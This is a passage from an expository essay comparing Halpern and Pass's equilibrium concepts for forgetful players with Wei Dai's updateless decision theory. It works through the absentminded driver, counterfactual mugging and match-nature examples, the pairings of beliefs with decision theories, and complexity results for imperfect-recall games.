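In all of these games, the player's forgetfulness is given. In their work on computational games, Halpern and Pass let players choose how much to remember. Each player picks a machine (an idealised computer program) to play for her. The machine's complexity, which might be its running time or number of internal states, reduces her payoff. The machine's current state determines what she knows. Extra states can store more information but may reduce her payoff further, so she may rationally choose to forget.

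Halpern and Pass build a version of the match-nature game in which the player chooses between two machines:

| | After left | After right | Cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple machine | stops, for 2 | matches, for 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Complex machine | matches, for 3 | matches, for 4 | 0.75 | 2.75 |

Unlike any strategy in the original game, the complex machine matches chance's move on both sides. Its complexity penalty exceeds the expected gain, so she chooses the simple machine. But if chance moves left, she would rather have the complex one, which gives her 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 instead of 2.

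The simple machine is an ex ante sequential equilibrium but not an interim one. Halpern and Pass's ex ante notion allows a player to switch machines at a state only if the switch leaves the complexity penalty unchanged in every run that does not reach that state. Switching after left fails this condition because the player would also incur the complex machine's penalty after right. Their interim notion allows the switch because a player who has seen chance move left no longer cares about the penalty after right.

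The two notions coincide if costs are local, meaning that a change at one state never affects the cost of runs that don't reach it. Costs based on running time or on the memory used in a particular run are local. A cost based on the total number of states generally isn't, unless the player can only switch to machines with the same number of states. Halpern and Pass compare this restriction to changing software without buying new hardware.

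In the example, suppose she lost the 0.75 only after left. The complex machine would then average (2.25 + 4)/2 = 3.125, so she would choose it from the start and have no reason to switch later.

Equilibria don't always exist in computational games. If randomising lowers a player's payoff in rock-paper-scissors, each player does better with a fixed move, but no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove that if players choose from a finite set of machines and the game has a Nash equilibrium, it also has an ex ante sequential equilibrium with the same distribution of outcomes.

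Local costs remove the conflict in the match-nature game, but not necessarily in the driver's game. Halpern and Pass's result depends on their own kind of belief, and it no longer holds if a player instead forms beliefs about where she is now, as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver does. Halpern and Pass note that a machine version of the driver's game can then have local costs and a Nash equilibrium but no interim sequential equilibrium.

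## How close is the definition to updateless decision theory?

Halpern and Pass's driver chooses his plan in the bar and keeps to it on the road. Updateless decision theory recommends the same, but Wei Dai introduced it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) to address a different problem, how to design an artificial agent's decision algorithm. According to the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, the best agent is the one whose policy, or mapping from observations to actions, is best as judged by its prior beliefs. Halpern and Pass don't make this comparison, and neither of their two papers on the definition cites this work.

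### How the theory works

Dai describes the agent as a program, S. Its input contains all the agent's memories and observations, and its output is the agent's action. The worlds the agent might be in are also programs, and some of them run S. For each possible output, S works out how those worlds would unfold, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. S never updates its probabilities on the input. It can ignore a world that doesn't run S on this input, but only because S's output for this input makes no difference there.

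Dai illustrates this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. Suppose the predictor is always right and the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on the result of the toss sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. An updateless agent compares policies across both outcomes of the toss. Paying leaves it with $5,050 on average, while refusing leaves it with $100, so it pays.

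Agents that follow updateless decision theory still use evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn with five red and five white, and has to state the probability that each ball will be red. The best policy is always to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls. This is 1/2 at first and 4/9 if the first ball is red, the same probabilities that ordinary updating gives.

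These problems are similar to the driver's. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that several copies of one program can count as a single player who forgets. One copy may run inside a simulation, without the real copy knowing what happened there. If the predictor simulates the agent, the simulated agent and the real one receive the same input and must respond the same way, like the driver at his two intersections.

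### The updateless driver

The driver's world program runs S at the first intersection and, if he continues, runs it again at the second with the same input. If he cannot randomise, exiting gives a payoff of 0 and continuing gives 1, so he continues. This is the best plan he could make at the bar, but no plan is action-optimal when he cannot randomise.

The world program can let the driver randomise by adding a fresh random number to the input at each intersection. His best policy is then to exit on one third of the possible numbers, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

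Aumann and colleagues analyse the planning and action stages separately. An updateless theorist would ask why the action stage needs its own analysis, since the driver could remember his best plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and carry it out.

One objection is that this leaves out something the driver should care about, his probability of being at the first intersection. But putting it back in is harder than it seems. This probability is 1/(2 − p) if he exits with probability p, so he can't settle it first and then choose the rule. Suppose he lets it change along with p and maximises his expected payoff at an intersection. The formula becomes

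(2 + 4p − 6p²)/(2 − p),

which is highest at p ≈ 0.47, a worse rule than 1/3 over a whole trip. The formula gives his average payoff per arrival at an intersection, so it counts a trip twice if he reaches both. It would be the right formula for pricing bets that someone offers him at every intersection, but he collects the payoff from the drive only once.

Another reply is that "I am at the first intersection" isn't a proper event to update on, because on some trips the driver is at both intersections at different times. "I reach an intersection" is true on every trip, so learning it doesn't change any probabilities. Halpern and Pass treat events similarly, since the beliefs in their definition are about whether play ever reaches a point. Neither approach gives the probability that the driver is at the first intersection now. He doesn't need that probability to choose a plan, but he might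 reasonably want to know it.

### Choosing one output or a whole policy

Dai's original theory chooses one output at a time, so it can fail when the agent has to coordinate its responses to different inputs. For example, suppose someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

Copy 1 asks what its choice implies about copy 2's. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and neither option yields a payoff. If each choice implies that copy 2 makes the opposite one, both options look equally good, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and choose A too.

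Dai revised the theory in 2010 to deal with this. McAllister (2011) formally states both versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The revised algorithm calculates the expected utility of every available mapping from inputs to outputs, without using its actual input, and picks the best. It then looks up the output that this mapping gives for its actual input. Both copies can now choose the same mapping, such as "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B". The driver who randomises needs the revision too, because different random numbers are different inputs, and the best policy has to assign some of them to exiting and the rest to continuing.

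Moving from choosing one output at a time to choosing the whole mapping from inputs to outputs resembles moving from testing one information set at a time to testing groups of them. In the match-nature game, b′ passes the single-set test, although b is better. An agent that chose one output at a time, and expected its other outputs to follow b′, would also stay with b′. Choosing the whole mapping gives b, as does Halpern and Pass's final test.

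In a one-player game, then, every sequential equilibrium is a policy that the revised updateless theory could choose. But Halpern and Pass start with a strategy and look for improvements, while Dai's algorithm compares all policies directly.

In the copies' game, "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B" is exactly as good as the reverse. But, as one participant argues in the discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, such ties aren't the reason for the revision. The original theory could fail even if both copies preferred one of the two arrangements, because copy 1's output alone doesn't determine what either copy will get.

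### Remembering the plan or working it out again

Halpern and Pass assume that a player commits to a strategy at the start and still knows it later. An updateless agent doesn't need to remember its strategy if it can calculate it again. In the original match-nature game, plan b is worth 3 and every other plan is worth less, so a player who has forgotten her plan can work out again that b is best when she has to choose between L and R.

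Halpern and Pass describe a symmetric variant in which this may not work. Stopping still pays 2, but a match now pays 3 on either side and a mismatch costs 6:

| Plan | After left | After right | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue only after left, then L | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Continue only after right, then R | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Always stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always continue, then L | 3 | −6 | −1.5 |

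The two best plans are tied, so a player who continues and then forgets her plan can't tell from the structure of the game whether to play L or R. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent player might stop on both sides. Continuing is worthwhile only if she is at least 8/9 sure that she will later choose the matching move, since 3 × 8/9 − 6 × 1/9 = 2, the payoff for stopping.

A fixed rule for breaking ties solves the problem. If she always takes the plan that comes first alphabetically, she reaches the same plan each time she does the calculation and averages 2.5. If she tosses a new coin to break the tie each time, she averages only 0.25, much worse than always stopping. McAllister notes that an agent that remembers its chosen mapping never has to repeat the calculation. So in one-player games, Halpern and Pass's remembered commitment and a repeatable calculation with a fixed tie-breaking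 rule both keep the player on one plan.

The definition and updateless decision theory can differ when there are other players. The driver fleeing from a policeman escapes half the time if she tosses a coin before the trip to choose between always exiting and always continuing. She can't work out how the coin landed by repeating the calculation on the road. Without some record of the toss, she can only randomise separately at each intersection, which guarantees her at most about a 38% chance of escape. An updateless agent could use the coin only if its input at both intersections included the result, which amounts to remembering it.

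### Unreached points and other players

Updateless decision theory has no separate requirement for points that play never reaches. In the earlier game, a player can take 2 at once by playing L, or play R and then choose between r and ℓ. The strategies "L and r" and "L and ℓ" are both worth 2 beforehand, so updateless decision theory ranks them equally, whereas Halpern and Pass accept only "L and r".

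Dai's updateless theory would give the same answer as Halpern and Pass's definition if the agent's prior allowed for small, independent slips. She would then sometimes play R by mistake, and after that r would have a higher expected payoff than ℓ. Halpern and Pass's definition always takes such slips into account.

With several players, the two approaches can recommend opposite actions. Suppose player 1 can stay out of a market, in which case she gets 1 and player 2 gets 3. If she enters, player 2 can give way, in which case she gets 2 and he gets 1, or fight, in which case both get 0. In a sequential equilibrium, player 2 gives way if she enters, because fighting would then leave him worse off, and player 1 enters because she knows this.

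Now suppose player 1 can predict player 2's policy before she moves. If he is updateless, he will adopt a policy of fighting and follow it even if she enters, since the policy keeps her out and gives him 3 instead of 1. Sequential equilibrium was designed to rule out this kind of threat, but the threat works here for the same reason that paying the predictor does in counterfactual mugging. Halpern and Pass hold the other players' strategies fixed when they test whether a player gains by switching, so their definition does not account for a policy's influence on someone who predicts it.

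Most opponents can't read each other's policies. If player 1 will enter whatever player 2 plans, player 2's best policy is to give way. Dai's theory relies on what Dai calls a mathematical intuition to estimate how the rest of the world depends on the agent's choice, and McAllister notes that Dai doesn't explain exactly how this works. The discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory* includes an example of this gap. Two people each write a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and neither program can see the other's code. It isn't clear whether the programs should cooperate. Halpern and Pass at least guarantee that every finite game has an equilibrium, although they don't say which one the players will reach if there are several.

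### Matching beliefs to decision theories

Another approach is to keep the driver's beliefs about where he is now and find a decision theory that uses them well. Tewolde and colleagues build on work by Briggs, Oesterheld and Conitzer, and others, which matches two ways of forming such beliefs with two decision theories. Under causal decision theory, the driver evaluates an action by what it brings about, so he treats his choice at any other intersection as fixed. Under evidential decision theory, he evaluates an action partly as evidence, so he assumes that he also follows the rule he adopts here at the other intersections.

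Causal decision theory pairs with frequency beliefs, and the combination gives Aumann and colleagues' action-optimality. Evidential decision theory pairs with beliefs that keep each trip's probability unchanged and divide it equally among the intersections on that trip.

Equal division looked like a poor way to form beliefs earlier, because it led a player to accept a losing bet, which paid $1.10 on heads and cost $1 on tails, but which she met once on heads and twice on tails. If the bet paid $3 on heads instead, taking it every time would gain 50 cents a game on average. The four combinations of belief and decision theory give different advice:

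| Beliefs | Decision theory | Bet that wins $1.10 | Bet that wins $3 | Driver's exit probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Causal | Refuse | Accept | 1/3 |
| Frequency | Evidential | Refuse | Refuse | about 0.47 |
| Equal division | Causal | Accept | Accept | about 0.26 |
| Equal division | Evidential | Refuse | Accept | 1/3 |

Only the two recommended pairings give the right answer on both bets. With equal division, heads has probability 1/2. An evidential player realises that accepting now means accepting twice on tails, so she values the first bet at ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 2 = −0.45, which is its true average. If she combined evidential theory with frequency beliefs, she would count tails twice, once in its probability and once in the size of the loss. If she combined causal theory with equal division, she would leave out the second loss.

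The evidential pairing also gives the driver the same expected payoff as Halpern and Pass's definition, although the two assign him different beliefs. Suppose he exits with probability p at both intersections. Each trip contributes its payoff once, however he divides the trip's probability between its intersections, so his expected payoff is 1 + 2p − 3p², as it was in the bar.

Tewolde and colleagues' evidential equilibrium lets a player change her rule at only one information set at a time. Their two equilibrium concepts coincide when there is no absentmindedness, so b′ satisfies both in the match-nature game. The best plan in any one-player game satisfies both, but worse plans can too. Halpern and Pass's group test and Dai's revised theory exclude b′ because they compare whole plans.

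### How hard is it to find the best plan?

Comparing whole plans can take a lot of computation. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best plan for a one-player game in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. For forgetful players, Tewolde and colleagues show that even deciding whether some plan reaches a given expected payoff is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every game unless P = NP.

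The difficulty lies in maximising a player's expected payoff, which is a polynomial in the probabilities she chooses. Its degree is at most the number of decisions she might make in one play of the game. The driver decides at most twice, so his payoff is quadratic and its maximum is easy to find. But Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial can arise from some game with imperfect recall, and maximising polynomials is hard in general.

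The problem is NP-hard even for games with a single information set and at most three moves in a row. An efficient method for getting arbitrarily close to the best payoff in these games is also unlikely to exist. The problem remains NP-hard without absentmindedness, even if the player has only two actions at each information set and the game lasts at most four moves.

In 2020, Gimbert and colleagues showed more exactly that deciding whether a plan can reach a target payoff is as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The best plan may require irrational probabilities even when the game is simple to describe.

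Action-optimal plans should be easier to find. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the equilibria of the causal pairing are exactly the points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum. Gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff, can therefore search for them. Finding one to high precision is complete for a class of problems called continuous local search, so no known method is efficient for every game. Finding an equilibrium of the evidential pairing is NP-hard.

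In a one-player game, every sequential equilibrium is a best plan, so finding one is at least as hard as finding a best plan. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that working out optimal play can be complicated, but say it is not that hard in many games. The difficulty also affects Dai's updateless algorithm. Dai describes it as a brute-force search only for simplicity and expects a real agent to use something cleverer. A forgetful player also has a practical reason to write her plan down, since otherwise she may have to solve the same hard problem at every decision.
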